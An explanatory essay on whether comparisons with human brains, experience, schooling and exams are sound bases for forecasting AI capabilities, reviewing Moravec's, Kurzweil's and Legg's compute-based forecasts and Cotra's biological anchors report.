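# Do Comparisons with Human Learning Help or Mislead Forecasts of AI Capabilities?

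## What does it take to turn a comparison with people into a forecast?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with people, using measures such as the computation a brain performs, the experience a child needs, a stage of schooling, a professional credential or the hours a task takes an expert. A human comparison is any forecast or measurement that relies on one of these. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, for instance, estimated when computer hardware would match the brain. A comparison alone is not enough to predict which abilities AI will gain or when. The forecaster also needs a bridging assumption, which is a claim that links the human quantity to an AI outcome, such as that an AI needs as much computation as a brain does. People who disagree about human comparisons are usually disagreeing about this assumption.

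### How developers train and test a language model

Most recent forecasts concern language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a very large formula loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training; nobody writes grammar or chemistry into the model by hand. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives text split into tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word) and predicts the next one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve similar predictions.

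Developers rarely publish all the numbers, but the K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, did so for a family of models built at a university in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 379 billion parameters, of which about 23.6 billion take part in processing any one token. Its pre-training ran through 15.1 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. To put one figure on that effort, forecasters count FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total that goes into training a model is its training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual rule:

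$$C \approx 6NT$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to compute each guess and four more to compute the correction. For the largest K2-Horizon model, 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule fits best when every parameter is used for every token, so this figure is rough. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain.

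After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results and penalizes bad ones. The K2 Team had its model use a search engine, a sealed-off computer or a simulated user, scored the outcome with a checker, and updated the parameters to favor whatever had succeeded. Developers use reinforcement learning with checkable answers especially for mathematics and code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. A model's skill can therefore jump wherever somebody has built a good checker, in an order that has little to do with the order in which schools teach people. The parameters don't change after training ends, but the model can still learn a task from material in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

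To measure the result, developers run the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls what information it receives and retains during the test and what actions it can take. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same benchmark.

It matters a good deal which group of people a model is compared with. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it advertised a score in the top tenth of candidates on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. Martínez, a researcher at MIT, re-examined that claim in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. The model's score of 298 out of 400 was in the top tenth only when compared with people retaking the exam. It was at the 69th percentile among all candidates and the 48th among first-time takers,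 according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*.

Test conditions also change a human baseline, so a claim that a model is "above human level" means little without details of the people and the test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 960 questions about images to 153 people and 20 models. Thirteen of the models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. On one benchmark of fine visual detail, the published human score was 98.95%, but participants in *HumanVQA* scored at most 60.6% on a sample of its items, perhaps because the targets were too small to make out on the screen. The same team checked 101 papers that introduced such benchmarks and found no human baseline in 52 of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting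 AI tests, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important difference between their test and the AI's.

### Why a true comparison can give a false forecast

A forecast based on a comparison with people is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: two things are alike in certain known respects, the first has some further feature, and therefore the second has it too. Listing more similarities doesn't make such an argument good. For example, "has the same color as", among swans, shares its logical properties with "has the same length as", among line segments. Swans of the same color flock together, but that is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

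The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for projecting a feature from a familiar case to a new one. The known similarities must be clearly connected to that feature in the familiar case. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would prevent it. When AI is compared with people, people are the familiar case and AI is the new one. A bridging assumption amounts to the claim that the comparison meets both conditions.

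The connection need not be a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory and guessed that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. He had a strong correlation but no mechanism, and he proposed an experiment to test his guess.

Suppose a country licenses its land surveyors by a written exam, and graduates who pass can usually run a survey alone after two years on the job. The exam doesn't test whether they can notice that an instrument has slipped on its tripod, because every candidate has already spent three summers in the field. A language model that has learned from textbooks and past papers scores well above the pass mark, so a forecaster predicts that it too will be running surveys alone in two years. Two years later, its score is even higher, but it still cannot run a survey.

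The forecaster's comparison was true and stayed true. Graduates who pass the exam tend to be nearly ready for the job, so Bartha's first condition holds. The second fails because the model's training lacks the fieldwork that links passing the exam to being ready for the job.

### Five kinds of comparison and what each takes for granted

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what a brain does, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". His *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this number of bricks is enough, but not the minimum needed. To get a date from such a figure, a forecaster has to assume that computation is the limiting factor and that the software will follow.

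A forecaster also has to get from the computation needed to run a system to the computation needed to train it, which is far greater. A machine doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 68 years to get through K2-Horizon's pre-training. That is close to a human lifetime, but the similarity alone doesn't show what the model can do. The biological anchors report of 2020 was an attempt to connect compute to capability, using biological quantities to estimate the compute needed for economically transformative AI.

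**The amount of experience.** DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games, as Carlsmith notes. A person who played ten games a day for eighty years would play 292,000. From a gap like this, people can forecast either that AI will stall when the data run out or that it will advance rapidly once someone finds out how people learn from so little. Both forecasts assume that a game or a word counts for as much in a machine's training as in a person's life. But a person also starts with a prior, meaning what a learner already knows or assumes before starting a task. Unless the comparison accounts for that prior, the two totals don't compare sample efficiency (how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill) on equal terms.

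A forecast can compare AI with a person at some **stage of life or schooling**. If this year's model is a bright schoolchild, the reasoning goes, an undergraduate comes next and then a PhD. This requires AI to acquire abilities in the order people do, and a forecast with dates also requires a fairly regular pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI abilities as "jagged" because the same systems did well on difficult benchmarks and failed at some basic tasks. Models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, when AI still could not do useful housework through a robot. People learn to clear a table long before they learn to prove theorems. The human order may hold better within a single subject than across all of them, but a forecaster who relies on it has to show that it holds.

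Ul Haq (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, gave 60 models 30 sample exams meant for human software testers, and two models passed all thirty. Forecasting from this that a model can do a tester's job assumes that exam performance carries over to the job, the same assumption that proved wrong for the surveyors' forecaster. It may not carry over if the exam's questions were in the model's training data, a concern that AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* raised about OpenAI's results. The exam may also not cover tasks in proportion to their share of the job. On the bar exam, GPT-4 did worst relative to practicing lawyers on the essays, which Martínez noted are closer to a lawyer's daily work in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*.

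Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object on more general grounds. Test designers calibrate an exam on a particular population, and outside it the score may not measure the same thing, much as a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number although there is no pulse. The property they want evaluators to check first is measurement invariance:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

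$X$ is the test score, $\xi$ is the underlying ability, $g$ is the test-taker's group and $F$ is the distribution of scores. In words, test-takers of equal ability should have the same distribution of scores whichever group they come from. If this does not hold for people and language models, a graduate and a model with the same score may differ in ability.

I think a forecaster could, in principle, get by with less than this. If exam scores had tracked later job performance across many past models, they would be useful predictors whatever they measured. But that evidence would come from AI systems, so the forecast would no longer depend on the comparison with human graduates.

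The evaluator METR (2026) rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people; models usually work much faster. Unlike "PhD level", hours are a real scale. But anyone using the measure still has to assume that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, and that the test tasks resemble the work in question.

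### How to judge such a forecast

Many comparisons with people are descriptions rather than forecasts. A baseline describes how a model performs relative to certain people, on certain tasks, on the day of the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test results do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use, so a baseline can mislead even about present usefulness. Forecasting requires a further inference, from the tested system to one that nobody has built yet. A baseline should therefore be judged as a description, and its accuracy should not be counted as a successful prediction.

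A forecast should give a date and an outcome that others can check. "Human-level AI" can't be checked until the forecaster defines it. Neither can artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, because definitions differ from one forecast to the next. There should also be a real chance that the outcome won't happen. Sühr and colleagues borrow the psychologist Paul Meehl's phrase that a good test puts a theory in "grave danger", and show how easily a test can fail to do so. Average human scores on a personality questionnaire lie near the middle of the scale. Because the questionnaire includes reversed items, a model that gives the same answer to every item can also score near the middle and look human.

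Next, the forecast should beat trend extrapolation, which means extending a measured curve without a theory of why it rises. If extending the trend in past benchmark scores would have predicted as well, the human comparison added nothing. Forecasts based on how long tasks take people are harder to judge, because human times supply the curve's units but the prediction comes from extending the curve. The units may still help if progress looks regular when measured in human hours and irregular on other scales.

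The hardest part is working out which of a forecast's assumptions made it right or wrong. Suppose the surveying model's developer had spent those two years training it on thousands of simulated surveys, and it had learned the job. The forecast would have come true, but not because of the exam. Brain-based forecasts raise the same difficulty because they combine an estimate of the brain with an assumed growth rate for computing. Carlsmith's main method gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a factor of ten thousand. If the computation a project can afford doubles every two years, crossing that range takes nearly 27 years; if it doubles every six months, it takes under seven. When computing grows quickly, a forecaster with a poor estimate of the brain can therefore still name nearly the right year. Misjudging the growth rate can put a forecast off by decades even if its estimate of the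 brain is excellent.

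## Did estimates of the brain's computing power predict when AI would arrive?

The earliest brain-based forecasts had three steps. The forecaster estimated how many operations the brain performs each second, extended the trend in computer prices to the year when an affordable machine would perform as many, and expected human-level AI at about that time. The last step assumes that somebody will have the right software by the time the hardware is cheap.

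Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to this view because his laboratory's mainframe in the early 1970s was too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision, a problem he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, but Moravec thought it needed faster machines.

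Moravec later found support in the field's history. From 1960 to 1990, according to his *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), most AI programs ran on computers that executed about a million instructions per second, and research stalled. The available speed then doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. Programs began to recognize speech, and robots drove across the country.

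### Scaling up from the retina

To find out how much faster computers had to become, Moravec needed a way to convert nerve tissue into computation. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did similar work. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina. Moravec took each one to report an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take

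$$10^6 \text{ detections} \times 100 \text{ instructions} \times 10 \text{ per second} = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain's volume is 1,500 cubic centimeters, about 100,000 times the retina's. Multiplying the retina's estimated computing power by that ratio gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Both numbers in that last multiplication are shaky. Carlsmith points out that, besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to the light. Neural networks that predict the retina's real output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, although they may use more computation than necessary. The ratio of brain to retina ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses (the connections between neurons), volume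 or energy use. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, but he later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Moravec's estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

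### Who dated the hardware, and who dated the intelligence?

Moravec's 2004 account of his changing forecasts for human-level robotic intelligence gives dates for when computers would be powerful enough, not when that intelligence would arrive. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale project could reach his first estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹² operations per second, in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take 20 years and the resources of the weapons laboratories. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he stopped assuming a big project and asked when an ordinary research budget would be enough.

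In the late 1990s, Moravec did predict when the intelligence would arrive separately from the hardware. He pictured AI as a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction among the peaks, and expected it to cover the peaks within half a century. In *Rise of the Robots*, he likewise predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He therefore expected AI to arrive about two decades after the cheap hardware it would run on.

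Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, gave separate dates for computers matching the brain's computing power and for machines reaching human-level intelligence. According to a summary of his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing ability by 2020. He later calculated, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, that a $1,000 computer would match the brain around 2023. His date for human-level intelligence was 2029, according to the publisher's text for *The Singularity is Nearer*. AI Impacts notes in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he also expected a machine to pass the Turing test, by being mistaken for a person in conversation, by that year. Kurzweil knew that the two dates needed different arguments, and said in Edge's *The Singularity* that most observers accepted the hardware forecast but that the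 software was "more controversial".

Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) that computer power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He forecast that "roughly human level AGI" would arrive between 2018 and 2036, with 90% confidence.

| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Date for the hardware | Date for the intelligence |
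|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2020 to 2030, for 10,000 dollars | None in his 2004 account |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030, for 1,000 dollars | About 2050 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2019, for 4,000 dollars | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | About 2023, for 1,000 dollars | 2029 |
| Legg, 2009 | Not used | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020, for the fastest supercomputers | Most likely 2025; average 2028 |

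### What happened to the hardware and the AI

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. By Carlsmith's figures, the V100, a graphics chip used for AI, cost about 10,000 dollars in 2020 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That was ten times the speed Moravec had forecast in 1988 for the same money. Legg's forecast was also close. The speed he expected of the fastest supercomputer in 2020 was about two and a half times that of Fugaku, a Japanese machine of that year.

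Kurzweil's forecast of a 2019 device was much further off. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, compares the device with an Apple iMac Pro that performed 11 trillion operations per second and cost more than 10,000 dollars. Graphics chips would have been a fairer comparison, but even the V100 had only 1/200 of the speed he forecast. It also cost more than the 4,000 dollars he forecast, which is about 6,000 dollars after inflation.

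If Kurzweil had used Moravec's brain estimate of 10¹⁴, he would have been wrong by less than a factor of two in speed per dollar. With his own estimate of 10¹⁶, he needed computing to improve much faster than it did. An Apple laptop mentioned in *Rise of the Robots* ran at 500 million instructions per second and cost 1,600 dollars. From that laptop to the V100, speed per dollar doubled about every 17 months, whereas Kurzweil needed it to double every ten. The comparison is crude because a laptop's instructions differ from a graphics chip's peak arithmetic. If the 17-month pace continued after 2020, 1,000 dollars would buy Moravec's 10¹⁴ in about 2025 and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ in about 2034.

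The predicted dates for machine intelligence have not yet passed, except Legg's most likely year, 2025. He had earlier given even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). This implies he thought it had not yet arrived. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, and it would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. A forecast of "human-level AI" for 2028 could therefore be right if it means minimal AGI but wrong if it means full AGI.

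### How many years of progress fit inside the uncertainty?

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating the brain's computation. He gave most weight to counting the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives his main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. This range assumes that a model has to reproduce only the signals a neuron sends to other cells, and that learning and slower chemical signaling don't add much to the total.

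Carlsmith got much more scattered results from Moravec's approach, which is to find a part of the brain that a machine can imitate and then scale up. Moravec's own retina figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, while the newer retina networks imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith also compared the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, with an image classifier, which gave a range of 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He had to guess how much of the cortex does work similar to the classifier's and how far the classifier falls short of people, and he calls these inputs "very made-up".

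Instead of counting operations, one of his other two methods starts from the brain's energy supply, about 20 watts, and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. With that supply, an ideal computer could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second, though this may not be a strict limit for the brain, depending on how it computes. The other method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, used it to get an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which Carlsmith had not checked.

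Even the main range of estimates spans a factor of 10,000, which allows a forecaster to choose from widely different dates. Computing power per dollar would take about 13 years to grow that much at the yearly doubling that Moravec reports for the late 1990s, and about 19 years if it doubled every 17 months. At the slower pace, 1,000 dollars would buy computing power equal to the brain's in about 2020 if the lowest estimate is right and in about 2039 if the highest is.

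### Running a brain-sized network and training one

Those dates are for running a system, which takes a certain number of FLOP per second while it is in use. Training takes a total number of FLOP, which developers can perform slowly on a few chips or quickly on many.

Training a model can take far more computation than running it. A model with 25 billion active parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. At 20 tokens a second, that comes to about 10¹² FLOP per second, a tenth of the low end of Carlsmith's main range for the brain. Training it on 14 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, would take about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to run the finished model at that speed for about 67,000 years.

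Suppose a brain-sized network needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run and has to train on a billion seconds of experience, or about 32 years. Training would then take 10²⁴ FLOP. Fugaku could do that in a month at full speed, but a computer running at Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ per second would need more than 300 years. A cheap computer that can run such a network would therefore be too slow to train it. We also can't work out from the brain's speed how much experience the network would need, so Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report had to treat that as a separate unknown.

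Moravec understood the difference, since he expected supercomputers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, to do the learning and pass the results on to every robot. Yet he based his date on when a $1,000 machine would match the brain, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to create one artificial human when real ones were so plentiful. But if the results can be copied, the developer gets far more than one artificial human from the expensive machine, so training can be worth paying for long before the equivalent of a brain costs $1,000.

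### Birds, planes and the missing algorithm

Some critics think the brain is too intricate for estimates of its computing power to predict when AI will arrive. Neurons seem to learn by different rules from artificial networks, other kinds of cell may matter, and nobody knows how people learn so much from so little data. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replies that a skeptic could have made the same complaint about birds before the first airplanes. Birds flap, grow new feathers, and soar and steer in ways that engineers couldn't explain, but people built airplanes without copying most of this. They succeeded at about the time when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, as Kokotajlo had guessed before he saw the data.

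He argues mainly that the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence that AI is hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient designs even where a crude one would do. If human-level AI required only a simple network ten times the size of the brain, the brain would still look exactly as intricate as it does now. A skeptic has to name a particular property of the brain and show both that AI needs it and that researchers won't work it out soon after they have enough computing power.

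I think this is a good reply to the complaint about intricacy, but it doesn't provide a date. Kokotajlo bases his timing on the comparison with engines, and he calls flight weak evidence. Readers of his essay offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample, since physicists have long known which temperatures and pressures they need and still have no fusion power stations. Another reader noted that flight evolved several times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. That may mean that intelligence is harder to produce.

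The more serious objection is McCarthy's, that hardware doesn't supply the algorithm. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. That was enough to match a whole brain by Moravec's 1988 estimate, but nobody knew how to write a program with human-level intelligence to run on it. By 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku had 400 times the speed that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, and there was still no such program.

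Still, better hardware does help produce the algorithms. As Carlsmith notes, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write. Legg argued in 2009 that faster computers also help researchers search for algorithms and let them get by with less efficient ones. Kokotajlo similarly argues that more aircraft designs will fly when engines have power to spare, although Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times stronger. In AI, somebody still has to find a learning method that keeps improving with more computation and data, and nobody can predict when that will happen from an estimate of the brain's speed.

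### Were the late-2020s dates lucky?

Only Kurzweil and Legg gave dates in the late 2020s for the intelligence itself, and their forecasts were not independent. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Other people guessed other years, and people naturally remember the forecasters who look right today.

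Their reasons were different, though, and we can check them before we know whether the date is right. Kurzweil expected the hardware to match the brain by about 2020 and engineers to develop the software largely by learning how the brain works. The hardware was late by his own estimate of the brain's computing power, and engineers created language models by training them on enormous amounts of text. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will have predicted the date correctly without describing how it would happen.

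Legg has a better claim to have been right for the reason he gave. He told Patel that he had expected computation and data to grow exponentially for decades, so anyone who found algorithms that could use them would benefit. He expected that during the 2020s developers would become able to train on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually make AGI possible. Computation and data did grow, and researchers found algorithms that could use them. His argument relies mostly on extrapolating trends, and its human comparison is with a lifetime's experience rather than the brain's operations per second.

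Moravec's record also suggests that estimates of the brain's computing power mattered less than the growth of computing. Between 1988 and 1998 he raised his estimate tenfold and cut the price he assumed for a matching machine by a factor of ten. His forecast then required a hundred times more computing power per dollar, but the date stayed at about 2030 because computers had begun to improve faster.

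Moravec wrote in 1998 that many experienced AI researchers thought fully intelligent machines were a few centuries away. If such machines arrive around 2030, forecasters who tracked hardware prices will have been far more accurate than those researchers. That would be good evidence that computing power was the right thing to track. It would be much weaker evidence for using estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive, a practice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects altogether. If the machines arrive several years later than 2030, Legg's forecast could still be right, because his 2009 range runs to 2036, but Kurzweil's would be wrong.

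## Why did the biological anchors report put transformative AI around 2050?

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when a machine could run a brain-sized network, but they left out the much larger amount of computation needed to train one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the training computation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). She asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She had in mind a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

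Her calculation has two halves, and an error in either can make the date wrong. The first half, which contains all the comparisons with biology, estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The second estimates when somebody would be able and willing to pay for that many FLOP, by extending trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms.

### From the brain to a training run

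Four of Cotra's six anchors start from the brain's speed, which she put at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in line with Carlsmith's estimate. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. Rohin Shah, editor of the Alignment Newsletter, summarized her reasons in a comment on her post *Draft report on AI timelines*. Human-made machines tend to use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but a transformative model could do without many skills that only our ancestors needed, which Cotra guessed would save a factor of ten. She settled on a tenfold increase after weighing these and other considerations.

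For three of the four, Cotra then used existing designs to estimate how many parameters such a network would have. Typical networks did 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran, and a model working at human speed might run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. A network doing 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would therefore have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centered her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

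Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra used results from existing models to estimate how many more:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person would in one second. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples, where $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Cotra's central value for $\alpha$ was 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

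$H$ is the horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of experience the model must process before it gets feedback on its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately. If it spends a simulated year trying to prove a theorem before anyone grades the attempt, $H$ is about 30 million seconds, and each example takes about 30 million times as much compute as one that lasts a second.

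With a horizon of 32 seconds and the 10¹³ examples in Shah's summary, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 10¹³, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra's median for short horizons was higher, at 10³¹ FLOP, probably because she combined whole probability distributions, while this calculation uses only their middle values.

### How long must the model wait for feedback?

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from a second to several years was plausible. She divided the possibilities into short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years).

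Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from the observation that people learn new skills from far less experience than neural networks do. A transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar work about as efficiently as a person, and Cotra doubted that researchers could hand-design an algorithm that did. They would more likely have to train a model to be a good learner, roughly as natural selection shaped animals to learn. Natural selection takes about a generation to distinguish the better learner of two similar animals. If training works the same way, a model may need months or years of experience before its developers can tell whether a small change has improved it.

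Developers might also find shortcuts. They can reward a sensible step without waiting for its result, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. Skills a model learns on tasks lasting minutes might also work on tasks lasting days. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes but beat people at games lasting about 20 minutes, largely because it was so good at fast combat that it didn't need excellent long-term strategy.

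Most training would mix quick and slow lessons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the examples teaches the quickest skills, the same share of what remains teaches the next quickest, and so on up to skills that take decades. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if it is 20%. Nobody in 2020 could measure the share for a transformative model, and knowing the brain's speed doesn't help estimate it.

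### A lifetime, a genome and half a billion years of evolution

Cotra's lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. That was only about ten times the computation DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, for roughly a million dollars.

She didn't believe so little compute would be enough. AI systems were already training on far more experience than a person gets, and babies may be born with useful priors about faces, objects and language. She therefore raised the estimate a thousandfold, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". She also ruled out amounts up to AlphaStar's and gave less weight to those somewhat above it, reasoning that a company would already have built TAI if so little compute were enough. This brought the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

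Google's PaLM later exceeded the unadjusted figure. It took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to a 2022 summary of Cotra's report by the research group Epoch AI, and it didn't transform the economy. A lifetime's worth of brain computation was therefore not enough with the methods of 2022.

The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by every animal brain since the first neurons appeared. Cotra took this period as 10¹⁶ seconds and assumed that an average of 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a tiny nematode worm's, which she put at 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying the three gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought researchers could probably do better than blind evolution, since AlphaStar had learned StarCraft with less computation than all those nervous systems performed in a single second.

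For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-based estimate of speed but cut the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, one for each byte of information in human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched among compact sets of instructions for building a brain, and researchers might do the same. With a horizon of 1 to 32 years, training would take about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. But each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at a time, and Cotra doubted that researchers would soon design such a network. She found the anchor more useful as a hint about how much slow feedback a normal network might need.

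She gave each anchor a weight, which was her probability that it best described the smallest amount of computation that would do:

| Anchor | What the estimate is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's speed and the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
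| Medium horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor suggests | Not estimated | 10% |

The lowest and highest medians differ by a factor of ten trillion. This range is much wider than Carlsmith's for the brain, because Cotra also had to estimate how a brain-like ability comes about.

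### From a number of FLOP to a year

The second half of the calculation used three rates of change. By Shah's account, Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, with the total reduction capped at between tenfold and 100,000-fold.

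The biological anchors report treated the probability that somebody could train a transformative model in a given year as the probability that they could afford the required computation. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) reported in *Biological Anchors* that this gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Regulation or a lack of suitable data could delay TAI beyond the year when developers can afford the computation, but they might also find a cheaper way to build it sooner. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly canceled out, and rounded 2052 to 2050. She thought a reasonable person could defend a median anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

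In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that the 2050 date had also been close to what she believed after considering other evidence. By then, she had moved her median to about 2040.

### Which growth rate was wrong?

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's work by using effective compute, a single measure that combines hardware and algorithmic progress. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them by economic value. He also assumed that AI would speed up research before it could do every task, which brought the date forward to the early 2040s.

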